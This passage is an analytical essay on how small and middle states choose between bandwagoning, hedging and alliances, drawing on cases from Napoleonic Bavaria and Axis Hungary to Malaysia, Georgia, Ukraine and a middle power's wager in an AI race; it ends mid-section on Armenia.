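In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) replied that Walt had described something close to surrender. People usually jump on a bandwagon to share in the winner's success, and Schweller argues that states do the same. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly to gain territory, not to protect itself from Germany. Schweller compares x, how much a state would sacrifice to gain something new, with y, how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. If x is greater than y, the state is dissatisfied, and a rising conqueror can attract it without threatening it. He uses the term "jackals" for lesser states that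 follow a conqueror for a share of the spoils.

### How often states join the stronger side

Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found far more balancing than bandwagoning. Eric Labs studied weak states in *Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (1992) and ranked bandwagoning last among their choices.

Schweller objects that both studies left out most of the states that join for gain. Walt counted only states under threat, and Labs only small states that wanted to keep what they had. Suppose ten states face a threat, of which eight balance and two give in, while 20 unthreatened states join the stronger side for land. Walt's method would find bandwagoning in two cases out of ten, but counting every joiner would give 22 out of 30. Schweller's many historical examples, mostly of great powers, show that states repeatedly joined for gain, but he didn't count the states that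 declined similar offers, so the examples can't be used to estimate a rate. Walt also tested whether economic and military aid attracts allies, and found that aid alone had little effect.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared great-power coalitions over five centuries. Great powers often allied against the leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. Coalitions against a state were fewer and smaller the more naval power it held, and other states were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers wanted access to markets more than their rivals' land. The data cover only great powers, but a small state has at least as much reason to ask whether the strongest power wants its territory.

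*Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (Whiteneck, 2001) examines the coalitions that Britain led against France between 1792 and 1815. It lists ten departures from these coalitions: three by Prussia, two each by Austria, Russia and Spain, and one by Portugal. Seven of the ten followed military losses, invasion or occupation. Whiteneck concludes that France had beaten most of these states rather than attracted them, and that they resumed fighting it when they could.

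Whiteneck explains their return with a game in which a continental state decides whether to join a coalition while France threatens to punish it. The state ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Without active British help, joining ranks 1 and staying out ranks 2, so the state stays out. With British money and troops, joining ranks 4 and staying out ranks 1, so it joins. British subsidies did rise, from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812. But the rankings are assumptions, so the game illustrates the explanation without testing it. The list also includes no German state except Prussia, itself a great power.

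Small states' choices may be a poor guide to whether a conqueror will succeed. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, points out that Denmark or Saxony hardly affected France's security, while Austria, Britain and Russia did. Fiammenghi argues that as a state grows stronger, other states first tolerate it and then combine against it. If it becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, they can only join it.

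Studies of present-day cases have not settled how common bandwagoning is. A recent book by Dylan Motin examines seven countries that aligned with China or Russia: Armenia, Belarus, Cambodia, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan and Serbia. In *Review*, Haym credits Motin with admitting that North Korea does not fit the book's theory. All seven countries bandwagoned, so we cannot tell from them how many others in a similar position refused.

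### Napoleon's German allies

Whiteneck writes that Austria's defeat at Austerlitz brought Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg under French control and that France forced their rulers to collaborate. This is wrong for Bavaria, which signed an alliance with France on 24 August 1805, more than three months before the battle. Napoleon promised to increase the power of Bavaria's ruling house in return for 20,000 troops. Schweller cites the historian R. B. Mowat's view that Baden's ruler also joined for gain, having already acquired a lot of land with French support in 1802 and 1803.

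Bavaria also had reason to fear Austria, which had tried to acquire it in the 1780s and invaded it in September 1805. By Walt's definition, Bavaria was arguably balancing against the nearer threat, even though it had joined the strongest power on the continent.

The alliance brought land and higher titles at first. Bavaria received the Tyrol from Austria, and its ruler became a king, as did Württemberg's. In 1806 sixteen German states left the Empire and formed the Confederation of the Rhine, with Napoleon as its protector. The larger members absorbed dozens of tiny neighbours.

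In return they owed Napoleon soldiers and obedience in foreign policy. The founding treaty required 63,000 men from the members, 30,000 of them from Bavaria. Bavaria sent about that many to Russia in 1812, and most never came back. The members also had to enforce Napoleon's ban on British trade. Membership did not guarantee survival. At the end of 1810 Napoleon annexed two members of the Confederation, Oldenburg and Salm.

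Bavaria left its alliance with Napoleon in time to survive. By the autumn of 1813 he had lost his army in Russia, and Austria had joined Russia, Prussia and Britain against him. On 8 October, Bavaria agreed to change sides and supply at least 36,000 men. Austria guaranteed the Bavarian king's sovereignty and promised compensation for any land he had to give up. A week later the coalition defeated Napoleon at Leipzig. Württemberg and Baden changed sides in November on less generous terms, but also survived. Baden ended the wars about four times as large as it had been in the early 1790s.

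Bavaria got good terms because Austria wanted its army before the decisive battle and did not want Prussia to reorganise Germany at the princes' expense. The king of Saxony, by contrast, stayed with Napoleon until Leipzig, where many of his troops deserted to the coalition. The victors took him prisoner and gave more than half his territory to Prussia.

### Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria under Hitler

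Hungary had lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War and wanted it back. Germany and Italy awarded Hungary part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and Hitler let it take more in March 1939. Hungary aligned its foreign policy with Germany's and left the League of Nations that April.

Romania had gained land from the same peace settlement and wanted to keep it. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union seized Bessarabia and northern Bukovina. Germany and Italy then made Romania give northern Transylvania to Hungary, and Germany pressed it to return southern Dobruja to Bulgaria. Schweller describes Romania as joining Germany for protection from the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria.

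Small states that joined the same great power could suffer very different losses. Hungary and Romania joined the Tripartite Pact in November 1940 and sent armies into the Soviet Union in 1941. Each feared that Hitler would favour the other in their dispute over Transylvania, which gave both a reason to keep contributing. Soviet forces destroyed most of those armies in the winter of 1942–43. Bulgaria joined the pact in March 1941, let German troops through to attack Greece, and occupied parts of Greece and Yugoslavia, but it never declared war on the Soviet Union or sent troops there.

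All three also took part in the murder of Jews. Romanian authorities killed at least 280,000 Jews in the territories they controlled. Bulgaria handed over more than 11,000 from the land it had occupied, but did not deport Jews from Bulgaria itself.

| State | Territory gained as an ally | How it tried to leave | What it kept in 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Parts of Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia | Announced an armistice in October 1944, but Germany stopped it | None of its gains |
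| Romania | Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, recovered in 1941 | Its king arrested the dictator in August 1944 and changed sides | Neither, but it regained northern Transylvania |
| Bulgaria | Southern Dobruja and occupied parts of Greece and Yugoslavia | Declared war on Germany in September 1944 as Soviet troops arrived | Southern Dobruja |

Hungary began secret talks with Britain and the United States in 1943, but Germany found out and occupied the country in March 1944. Hungarian officials then helped the Germans deport more than 430,000 Jews in about eight weeks. When the regent, Miklós Horthy, announced an armistice that October, German forces seized his son and installed a Hungarian fascist government. Romania's switch succeeded partly because the Soviet army had just broken through the front and could reach Bucharest within days. An ally that wants to change sides needs the new patron's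 army to arrive before the old patron can punish it.

The Soviet Union then imposed communist governments on all three countries. Joining Germany does not fully explain this, because Poland and Czechoslovakia, which Germany had attacked or broken up, came under Soviet control too. But the choice affected how many people died. Poland lost about a fifth of its population, a far larger share than Romania or Bulgaria.

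### When the winner no longer needs its allies

Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, warned that joining the dominant power means trusting in its "continued benevolence". The ally has something to offer while a war lasts, but much less afterwards.

In the first section's example, conquest was worth 25 to the great power and the state's independence was worth 15. Suppose the state joins the great power and provides troops and bases, which raise the value of its independence by 20, to 35. The state is now safe. If the great power then wins the war completely, it no longer needs the troops and bases, so the value of independence falls back to 15. It also no longer fears rivals, whose reactions had lowered the value of conquest by 20. Conquest is now worth 45, so the state is in more danger than before it joined.

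Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, describes a similar trade-off for European great powers between 1683 and 1913. Joining a potential hegemon protected a state from hostile neighbours but made hegemony more likely. A very small state faces less of a trade-off, because its help will hardly change who wins. If it can predict which side will win, it may as well join that side, though the winner will still have power over it afterwards.

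Napoleon and Hitler both lost in the end, so their allies' fates don't show how a secure victor would have treated them. But even during the wars, both men turned on states that were helping them. Spain was Napoleon's ally and let his troops cross its territory to attack Portugal in 1807. The next year he used those troops to replace its royal family with his brother. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 while it was still sending him grain and oil. Schweller thinks both men brought about their own defeat by attacking states willing to work with them. A cautious conqueror has good reason to treat allies well, but only while it still has enemies they could join.

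After defeating Austria in 1866, Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, none of which had taken its side. Oldenburg and other small states that had supported Prussia kept their rulers and domestic institutions, but joined a federation in which Prussia controlled foreign policy. Joining the winner thus preserved their existence and much of their self-rule. But Prussia did not annex Saxony, which had fought for Austria, largely because Austria and France insisted that it survive.

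### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power makes a "Vassal's Wager", a term introduced in 2025, when it allies with a superpower in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It hopes that the superpower will win and then respect its ally's sovereignty.

The argument for joining the strongest power depends on the assumption that access to AI will largely determine which states are powerful. Once AI systems do most AI research, the best systems will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage will keep growing. Eventually the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other state or group of states could resist it. Middle powers could neither catch up nor stop the race on their own.

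The wager succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. This resembles Fiammenghi's last stage, in which no coalition can defeat the leader. The middle power could no longer change sides, as Bavaria did when its patron weakened.

War or loss of control would harm neutral countries too, so the danger of either is not by itself a reason to refuse the wager. Suppose the race has a 60 per cent chance of ending without either disaster, and each superpower is equally likely to win. The probability that the winner would spare the ally is 0.8 if the winner is its patron and 0.2 if it is the rival. The ally's chance of keeping its sovereignty is then 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 30 per cent. If either winner would spare a neutral with a probability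 of 0.4, the neutral's chance is only 24 per cent. On these invented figures, the ally would probably lose its sovereignty but would still have a better chance than a neutral. An agreement that raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 80 per cent would give a neutral a 32 per cent chance, slightly more than the wager offers. The same paper proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence.

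The assumptions are also open to dispute. If AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research, the leader's advantage may not keep growing, and the paper accepts that the future would then be harder to predict. A winner also might not want to dominate its allies. It could conquer them easily, but it might gain very little from their land or labour.

Forethought, a research organisation, also expects that superintelligence would leave middle powers far behind, but thinks they have leverage now because the United States needs their help to beat China. The United Arab Emirates is a limited precedent. It traded money and energy for access to American AI, and became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. Chatham House considers the country a valued partner rather than a vassal.

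A middle power should therefore bargain before the race is decided, as Bavaria did before Leipzig. It would do better to ask for computing power on its own soil or a share in controlling the AI systems than for a promise of good treatment later. But these concessions would protect it only if the winner could not take them back. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would do little to protect the UAE from a superpower that could seize it or shut it down remotely.

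## Keeping ties with rival powers at once

A small state may not know which great power will win, or how the winner would treat it. Many governments respond by hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers and preparing fallback options so that they do not depend on any one power winning. The term comes from finance, where an investor offsets a possible loss on one bet by placing another that would pay out if the first one lost.

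Kuik (2020), in *Light or Heavy Hedging*, sets three tests for hedging. The state does not take sides between the rivals. It adopts measures that counteract one another, some pleasing a great power and others displeasing it. It uses these measures to keep its gains while building a fallback position. Balancing and bandwagoning fail the first test because both mean choosing a side. Neutrality usually fails the second because a neutral state keeps out of a war and treats both sides alike, whereas a hedging state may buy weapons from one power and sell most of its exports to the other.

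Indecision is harder to tell apart from hedging, and outsiders often cannot do it. An undecided government may also have ties with everyone, but it has not deliberately given something up to protect itself in case things go wrong. Alexander Korolev notes in *When Hedging Fails* (2025) that governments rarely announce that they are hedging, and that there may be no single decision to do so.

Whether a small state should hedge depends partly on how likely a rising power is to turn hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that aligning with the power brings the state 20 if the power stays friendly and −30 if it turns hostile, while aligning against it brings 0 either way. Hedging gives up 4 in both cases but avoids 20 of the loss if the power turns hostile, so it brings 16 in the first case and −14 in the second. If p is the probability of hostility, aligning with the power has an expected value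 of 20 − 50p, and hedging has one of 16 − 30p. Hedging is the best choice when p is between 20 and about 53 per cent. Below that range the state should align with the power, and above it the state should align against it.

### Malaysia's five policies towards China

Until the late 1980s Malaysia saw China as a long-term threat, partly because China supported Malaysia's banned communist party. The party gave up its armed struggle in 1989, and relations improved quickly. Kuik, in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?*, divides Malaysia's policy from 1990 to 2005 into five components. The first three in the table aim to gain from China while relations are good, and the last two aim to limit the damage if relations worsen.

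| Component | Purpose | Malaysian example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic pragmatism | Profit from trade despite political differences | Trade with China grew from $2.4 billion in 1995 to $19.3 billion in 2004 |
| Binding engagement | Draw China into regular talks to encourage restraint | Malaysia invited China to a 1991 meeting of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations |
| Limited bandwagoning | Win political favours by siding with China on selected issues | The two agreed in 1995 to reject outside mediation over the disputed Spratly Islands |
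| Dominance denial | Keep other powers involved so that China cannot dictate terms | Malaysia maintained close relations with all the major powers |
| Indirect balancing | Prepare militarily without naming an enemy | Malaysia kept defence ties with the United States, and with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore |

Each set of policies reduces a risk that the other creates. Deferring to China could make Malaysia dependent on it, and ties with other powers limit that danger. Military ties with the United States could provoke China, so Malaysia keeps them quiet and reassures Beijing. Korolev reports that a Malaysian defence minister publicly denied that Malaysia would let American spy planes fly from a base in Sabah, on Borneo.

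Deference seems to have brought Malaysia some benefits. In 1999 it built structures on two disputed reefs in the Spratlys. The Philippines protested vehemently, but China responded mildly.

It is less clear that Malaysia adopted the military part of its hedge as a counterweight. Kuik points out that Malaysia's defence ties with Western countries date from the Cold War and were not a response to China's rise. This supports the claim that Malaysia was not balancing against China, but it also means that Malaysia already had part of the hedge and only needed to keep it.

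### Does the term explain anything?

Scholars have at some point described almost every state in the Asia-Pacific except North Korea as hedging, including American allies such as Japan and Australia. Nearly every government trades with its large neighbours, attends meetings with them and maintains an army. If all of this counts as hedging, the term describes ordinary diplomacy. Columbia SIPA's *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), a summary of a book by Kuik, calls hedging the usual behaviour of states that are not great powers, but how common it is depends on how broadly one defines it.

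Kuik replies that a state must pass all three tests, so trade alone is not hedging. But his list of components is flexible. Singapore counts as a hedger even though it rejected one of them, limited bandwagoning, and Kuik later added a sixth, economic diversification. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) observe that scholars who call hedging a strategy have said little about what that label adds to our understanding of its ends and means.

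Darren Lim and Zack Cooper proposed a narrower definition in 2015, which counts only behaviour that leaves a state's security alignment ambiguous. Trading with everyone does not qualify, because it need not harm a state's relations with either power. Malaysia would probably still qualify, since it has defence ties with the United States and signed a defence agreement with China in 2005. Korolev keeps the broader definition, arguing that security and trade become harder to separate as great powers compete.

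The narrow definition is better for counting hedgers because it excludes things that almost every state does. But no definition explains why a state hedges. UKM's *New Publication*, a notice from the National University of Malaysia, summarises the explanation in Kuik's book. In Kuik's account, a state's certainty about its main threat and its main ally's support determines whether it hedges, and domestic politics shapes how. This explanation is more useful than a label because evidence could show it to be wrong.

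### Korolev's account of success and failure

Korolev asks why some hedges fail. A hedge succeeds if the state keeps its territory and its ability to act independently, and fails if the state loses either. A state that gives up one to protect the other has partly succeeded.

Three variables are meant to explain the outcome. The first is structural uncertainty, or how unclear the great powers' strength and intentions are. Korolev measures strength by national income and military spending, and intentions by whether each great power seeks military cooperation with small states near its rival. The second is whether the small state has a protective option, such as an ally firmly committed to helping it. The third is prudence, or how accurately its leaders judge the other two. When uncertainty is high, mistakes do little harm and a state may not need a protector. As rivalry intensifies and uncertainty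 falls, the state needs protection more and has less room for error.

Imprudent leaders hedge to maximise gains. They work closely with one great power on matters that the other finds threatening, hoping to profit from the powers' competition. Korolev's *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how prudent leaders hedge to limit risk. They accept that they have little influence, cooperate on less contentious matters, spread their ties across many countries and doubt promises of protection.

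**Georgia.** Mikheil Saakashvili became president in 2004 and made his first state visit to Moscow. In May 2004 Russia helped him remove a rebellious regional leader. But Georgia also sent about 2,000 soldiers to Iraq and sought to join NATO, which declared in April 2008 that Georgia would one day become a member. The next month the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, sent Saakashvili a warning that the United States would not fight Russia for Georgia. In July she visited and promised to do everything possible to help resolve Georgia's conflicts with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions that Russia supported. Saakashvili seems to have believed the encouragement more than the warning. Georgian forces attacked South Ossetia's capital on 7 August, Russia invaded, and no one came to Georgia's defence.

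Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president from 2010, negotiated an association agreement with the European Union while seeking partial membership of the Russian-led customs union. Members of a customs union charge a common tariff on imports, so Ukraine could not join one and also set up its own free-trade area with the EU. Both sides told Yanukovych this. Ukraine still signed a memorandum with the customs union in May 2013, and he assured the EU the same day that the association agreement was unaffected. Russia imposed trade sanctions and offered $15 billion in credits. That November, a week before he was due to sign the EU agreement, Yanukovych suspended it. Protests drove him from power, and Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in the east. Ukraine had received security assurances in 1994, but no ally was obliged to defend it.

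Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines all have disputes with China in the South China Sea. Malaysia has played them down and told both China and the United States that it dislikes their rivalry there. Vietnam refuses military alliances and foreign bases, and has formed about two dozen partnerships with other countries. It values Russia partly because Russia is also close to China.

The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, but President Rodrigo Duterte chose not to press China over the ruling. He doubted that the Americans would fight for disputed waters and pushed them to say whether the treaty applied there. In 2019 they confirmed that it did. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases and moved towards balancing against China.

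| State | Outcome | Structural uncertainty | Protective option | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Failure | Absent | Unavailable | Imprudent |
| Ukraine | Failure | Absent | Unavailable | Imprudent |
| Philippines | Partial success | Disappearing | Available | Prudent |
| Vietnam | Success | Disappearing | Unknown | Prudent |
| Malaysia | Success | Disappearing | Unknown | Prudent |

### Problems with the scores

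Korolev calls the study a "plausibility probe" rather than a rigorous test. In the two failed cases, leaders were imprudent, but there was also no structural uncertainty and no protector. Because these three factors vary together across the five cases, the study cannot show which one mattered. To isolate the effect of prudence, we would need a reckless government in Southeast Asia or a cautious one in Ukraine's position. Korolev names Kazakhstan, another neighbour of Russia, as a state that has preserved its room for manoeuvre, but does not examine it.

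The score for uncertainty is also doubtful. According to the text, neither region had reached zero uncertainty, yet the summary of the cases scores uncertainty as absent in Georgia and Ukraine. And the measure tracks how intensely great powers compete rather than how predictable they are. Russia and the West were clearly at odds over Ukraine in 2013, but few people expected Russia to annex Crimea.

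Prudence is easy to judge with hindsight. Korolev concedes that some would call Duterte's diplomacy clumsy and reckless, but scores it as prudent because Duterte checked the American commitment before relying on it. The score for Yanukovych understates his caution. In 2010 Ukraine dropped its bid to join NATO and extended Russia's lease on its naval base in Crimea. His final decision also favoured Russia. Ukrainian protesters, rather than a great power, removed him, and domestic opposition is not one of the three variables.

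Georgia may not have been hedging when it was defeated in 2008. By then it was seeking to join one side's alliance, so it fails Kuik's first test, and its defeat looks more like a failed attempt at balancing. Its later history is a better example of hedging. After a new party, Georgian Dream, won the 2012 election, Georgia rebuilt its trade with Russia and signed an association agreement with the EU in 2014. It did this without a protector and next to a power that had recently invaded it. Under Korolev's model, this should have been very difficult if uncertainty had already vanished by 2008.

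The Southeast Asian successes also depended partly on how China behaved. It invaded Vietnam in 1979, but since the Cold War ended it has pressed its claims at sea without invading any of the three countries. Nobody knows how well their present policies would work if it did invade. Korolev cites Vietnam's reluctance in early 2023 to upgrade its ties with the United States as a sign of caution. Vietnam did upgrade them that September, to the same rank as its ties with China and Russia. The upgrade is still consistent with hedging, but it shows that a hedger can move closer to one power without necessarily provoking the other.

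### A strategy, or something rivals permit?

Tension theory, which dates from 2023, attributes less to leaders. It explains a small state's policy by the level of tension between the great powers and by whether one of them is available as an ally. When tension is low, small states can act as neutral bridge-builders and pursue their other interests. When tension is high, they put survival first and ally with a great power willing to protect them. If there is none, they accommodate the power that threatens them and keep their distance from its enemies.

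The evidence comes from northern Europe in the early Cold War. Finland, which had no protector, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1948, while Norway joined NATO in 1949. Sweden fits the theory less well, because it stayed outside NATO but secretly prepared to receive Western help. The theory also excludes Norway before the German invasion of 1940, because its leaders did not realise how much the great powers wanted its territory. But this exception suggests that leaders' judgement matters, as Korolev argues.

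In both tension theory and Korolev's model, rivals can make hedging impossible. In the earlier example, hedging reduced the small state's payoff by 4. Suppose each great power now punishes the small state for its ties with the other, and the reduction grows to 12. Hedging is then worth 8 − 30p, which is less than the better of the two alternatives at every value of p. The small state therefore does better by choosing one of those alternatives, even if it is as uncertain as before.

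Rival powers do not always want to make hedging harder. Bullying a valuable hedger may drive it to the other side, so reassuring it can be safer. Britain and Germany both had reason to reassure the Netherlands in the early twentieth century, as the United States and China do with Singapore today. Ukraine was also valuable to both sides, but each side had a project that excluded the other. Malaysia has had an easier choice because it can belong to several free-trade agreements at once.

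Hedging is a strategy only within limits that the rivals set. A careful government can make its ties with one power less alarming to the other and delay having to choose, but it cannot prevent both from demanding an answer. Kuik and Jamil (2024), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, accept that hedging ends when the conditions for it diminish. The state then depends on its fallback. The Philippines could turn to a treaty ally, while Malaysia has no great power that has promised to defend it.

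## Living under a protector, and being abandoned by one

A small state that can no longer keep ties with both rivals may ask one of them for protection. It then risks abandonment, in which the protector does not come when an enemy attacks, and entrapment, in which the protector drags it into one of the protector's own wars. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that steps that lower an ally's risk of abandonment tend to raise its risk of entrapment.

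### A small ally's choice

Suppose a small state must decide how closely to tie itself to its protector. With loose ties, it has a 60 per cent chance of being defended if attacked and a 5 per cent chance of being drawn into one of the protector's wars. If it hosts bases and sends troops abroad when asked, those chances rise to 90 and 20 per cent. An attack would do it 30 units of harm with the protector's help and 100 without, and a war elsewhere would do it 40.

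If q is the probability of an attack, the expected loss is 58q + 2 with loose ties and 37q + 8 with close ties. If q is the same in both cases, close ties are better only when it is above about 29 per cent. But close ties may also discourage an attack. If they cut its probability from 20 to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 11.7 with close ties and 13.6 with loose ones. So the choice depends heavily on how much the alliance deters the enemy, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

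Protectors face a dilemma too. According to Snyder, a firm and explicit promise deters the enemy best, but a vague one gives the protector more control over its ally, which may become reckless if it feels sure of support. Small states therefore tend to want clearer promises than protectors want to give. The side that needs the alliance less usually gets its way. Before 1914, France took on heavier obligations to Russia because it needed Russia badly, and it got firmer commitments from Britain because Britain needed France. Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in the Cold War because neither superpower could easily give up its European allies, and the allies had nowhere else to turn.

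Great powers also worry about entrapment, but it seems to be rare for the strongest of them. Michael Beckley, writing in War on the Rocks, examined American conflicts over 65 years and found only five in which an alliance even appeared to have drawn the United States in. Small allies more often join their protector's wars to earn its loyalty. Denmark, for example, lost more than 40 soldiers in the American-led war in Afghanistan, a very high number for its population.

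A protector's distant wars can also make abandonment more likely. ISSF's *Article Review 112 on "Divided Priorities"* discusses evidence from the Vietnam War that allies often oppose such wars because they fear the protector will have too little left to defend them. Allies also do not always want their protector to stand by its other allies. *What Allies Want* uses the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 to argue that America's other allies did not want it to support Taiwan whatever the risk, since that could have started a war involving them.

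Careful drafting can ease the dilemma between abandonment and entrapment, but not remove it. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* studies how states use precise treaty terms and joint institutions to manage both risks. Turkey's 1939 alliance with Britain and France included one such term, which exempted Turkey from any action that could draw it into war with the Soviet Union. The exemption protected Turkey from entrapment but also gave it a legal way not to help its allies.

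### Shelter in peacetime

Snyder's dilemma is about war, but small states also need outside help in peacetime, according to shelter theory, which Baldur Thorhallsson and others developed largely from the history of Iceland. Political shelter is diplomatic and military backing. Economic shelter includes loans, access to markets and help with a currency. Social shelter is access to the universities, ideas and professional contacts that a small society cannot provide for itself.

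The argument rests on the limits of a small population. Thorhallsson points out that a large country can move money from booming regions to struggling ones, and its workers can move the other way. A small country that depends on fish or banking may have no booming region to draw on when that industry fails. It also has few diplomats, and may lack the specialists to handle an epidemic or a cyberattack.

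Iceland has no army. It was a founding member of NATO in 1949, and a 1951 defence agreement let American forces use the base at Keflavík. The United States also gave Iceland generous economic aid after the Second World War. Many Icelanders, however, saw the base as a threat to their independence and culture. The United States valued Iceland mainly as a place from which to watch Soviet submarines and aircraft. As that need shrank, the United States became less interested in Iceland, and it withdrew its forces in 2006.

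Two years later Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within days. The US Federal Reserve had just offered emergency dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but turned Iceland down. Britain, a NATO ally, used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of one of the banks. Iceland asked Russia for a loan before it got help from the International Monetary Fund and the Nordic countries. Haddad's introduction to *The Statecraft of Small States* (Haddad, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports Thorhallsson's conclusion that a small state needs more than one provider of shelter and that relying on a single great power is dangerous in the long run.

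Iceland's recovery supports the first half of that conclusion. Iceland already had other partners, including the European Union. It had joined the EU's single market in 1994 by agreeing to adopt many EU rules that it has no vote on. The case is weaker evidence for the theory's broader claim that small states fundamentally depend on shelter. Singapore built one of the best-equipped armed forces in Southeast Asia after Britain announced it was leaving, which suggests that a rich small state can supply part of its own protection. Pedersen's *Small states shelter diplomacy* (2023) adds that the theory does not yet specify how shelter works in practice or how it differs from free riding on a stronger state.

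### How often allies keep their word

Early statistical studies found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of the promises these studies counted as broken had never been made. Some treaties apply only to one enemy or region, and others do not require anyone to fight. Using data that ended in 1944, they compared what states did with what their treaties required and found that alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time.

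Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the same approach to 2003 and found that only 50 per cent of promises were kept, or 41 per cent for defence pacts. Figures in *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a Norwegian defence research report, help explain the drop. The dataset contains 59 tests of an alliance up to 1944 and 43 afterwards, and 41 per cent of the total is 42 kept promises. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95 per cent, which matches six out of 43 and so is almost certainly the rate for the later period. That leaves 36 out of 59, or 61 per cent, for the earlier period. Most of the difference therefore comes from the years that Leeds and colleagues did not cover. Some of the rest probably reflects the kinds of promise counted, because their 74.5 per cent also includes pacts of offence and non-aggression.

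The coding rules lower the later rate further. An ally counts as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. By this standard the United States kept none of its alliance promises between 1945 and 2003. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, and American warships escorted the convoys that supplied them. The islands held out, but the dataset counts this as a broken promise. It also counts two American failures in the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both, and could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

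*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) found that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over 200 years, which is between the two earlier estimates. It also found that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure among those larger alliances.

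These rates cover only alliances that failed to prevent a war. An enemy that expects the protector to fight will usually leave its ally alone, so the most reliable alliances seldom enter the data. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them, the protector would keep its word 90 per cent of the time, and enemies attack 5 per cent of the allies. In the other 20, the protector would keep its word 20 per cent of the time, and enemies attack 50 per cent of the allies. There would be four attacks in the first group and ten in the second, and protectors would fight in 5.6 of the 14 cases on average, or 40 per cent. If enemies had attacked at random, protectors would have fought 76 per cent of the time.

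*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* found that unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets, which suggests that enemies consider an alliance's weakness when choosing whom to attack. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. Some of the untested alliances may have been in peaceful places, which is how Nieman and Gibler explain why democracies look like better allies than they are. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty should therefore not treat the low rate at which allies help in wartime as its own chance of receiving help. The rate is more relevant to a government that an enemy is already preparing to attack, because the enemy may have chosen it for its weak alliance.

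### Czechoslovakia, 1938

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) links broken alliance promises to changes in power or policymaking since the allies signed. France's broken promise to Czechoslovakia fits this pattern well. The two countries allied in 1924, when the peace treaty still limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, and a 1925 treaty committed France to help if Germany attacked. By 1938 Germany had rearmed and absorbed Austria, and Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the border region where most of Czechoslovakia's three million German speakers lived.

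France had a clear obligation to fight but no troops in Czechoslovakia. It could help only by attacking Germany from the west, and it had spent years building an army and fortifications for defence. It also did not want to fight without Britain, which had no treaty with the Czechs. On 21 September Britain and France told Prague that France would not fight if Prague rejected their plan for giving up the territory and war followed. The Soviet Union had promised to help only if France did so first, so the French decision released it from that promise.

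At Munich on 30 September, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed on the transfer without Czechoslovakia taking part in the talks. The country lost its border fortifications along with the land. Britain and France had offered to guarantee what remained, but when German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, the British government said the guarantee had lapsed because Slovakia had declared independence the day before.

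### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept operational control of them. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. They also promised to seek UN Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

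The Budapest Memorandum did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine, and American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" for this reason. When Russia broke the memorandum by seizing Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations, and Russia declined to take part. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. Snyder uses "abandonment" to mean breaking a specific alliance obligation. In that narrow sense, the United States and Britain did not abandon Ukraine, because they had promised very little.

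Ukraine's earlier hedging had not won it an ally to fill this gap. After Russia's full invasion in 2022, Western countries sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons and money, far more than the memorandum required, because they wanted Russia to fail. But they did not send armies. The help a state eventually receives may differ greatly from what a treaty promises, though a state planning its defence cannot count on help that no one is obliged to give.

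### Armenia, 2020 to 2023

Armenia seemed to have the protection that the other two lacked. It belonged to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Russia also kept several thousand soldiers at Gyumri, in Armenia's north-west.

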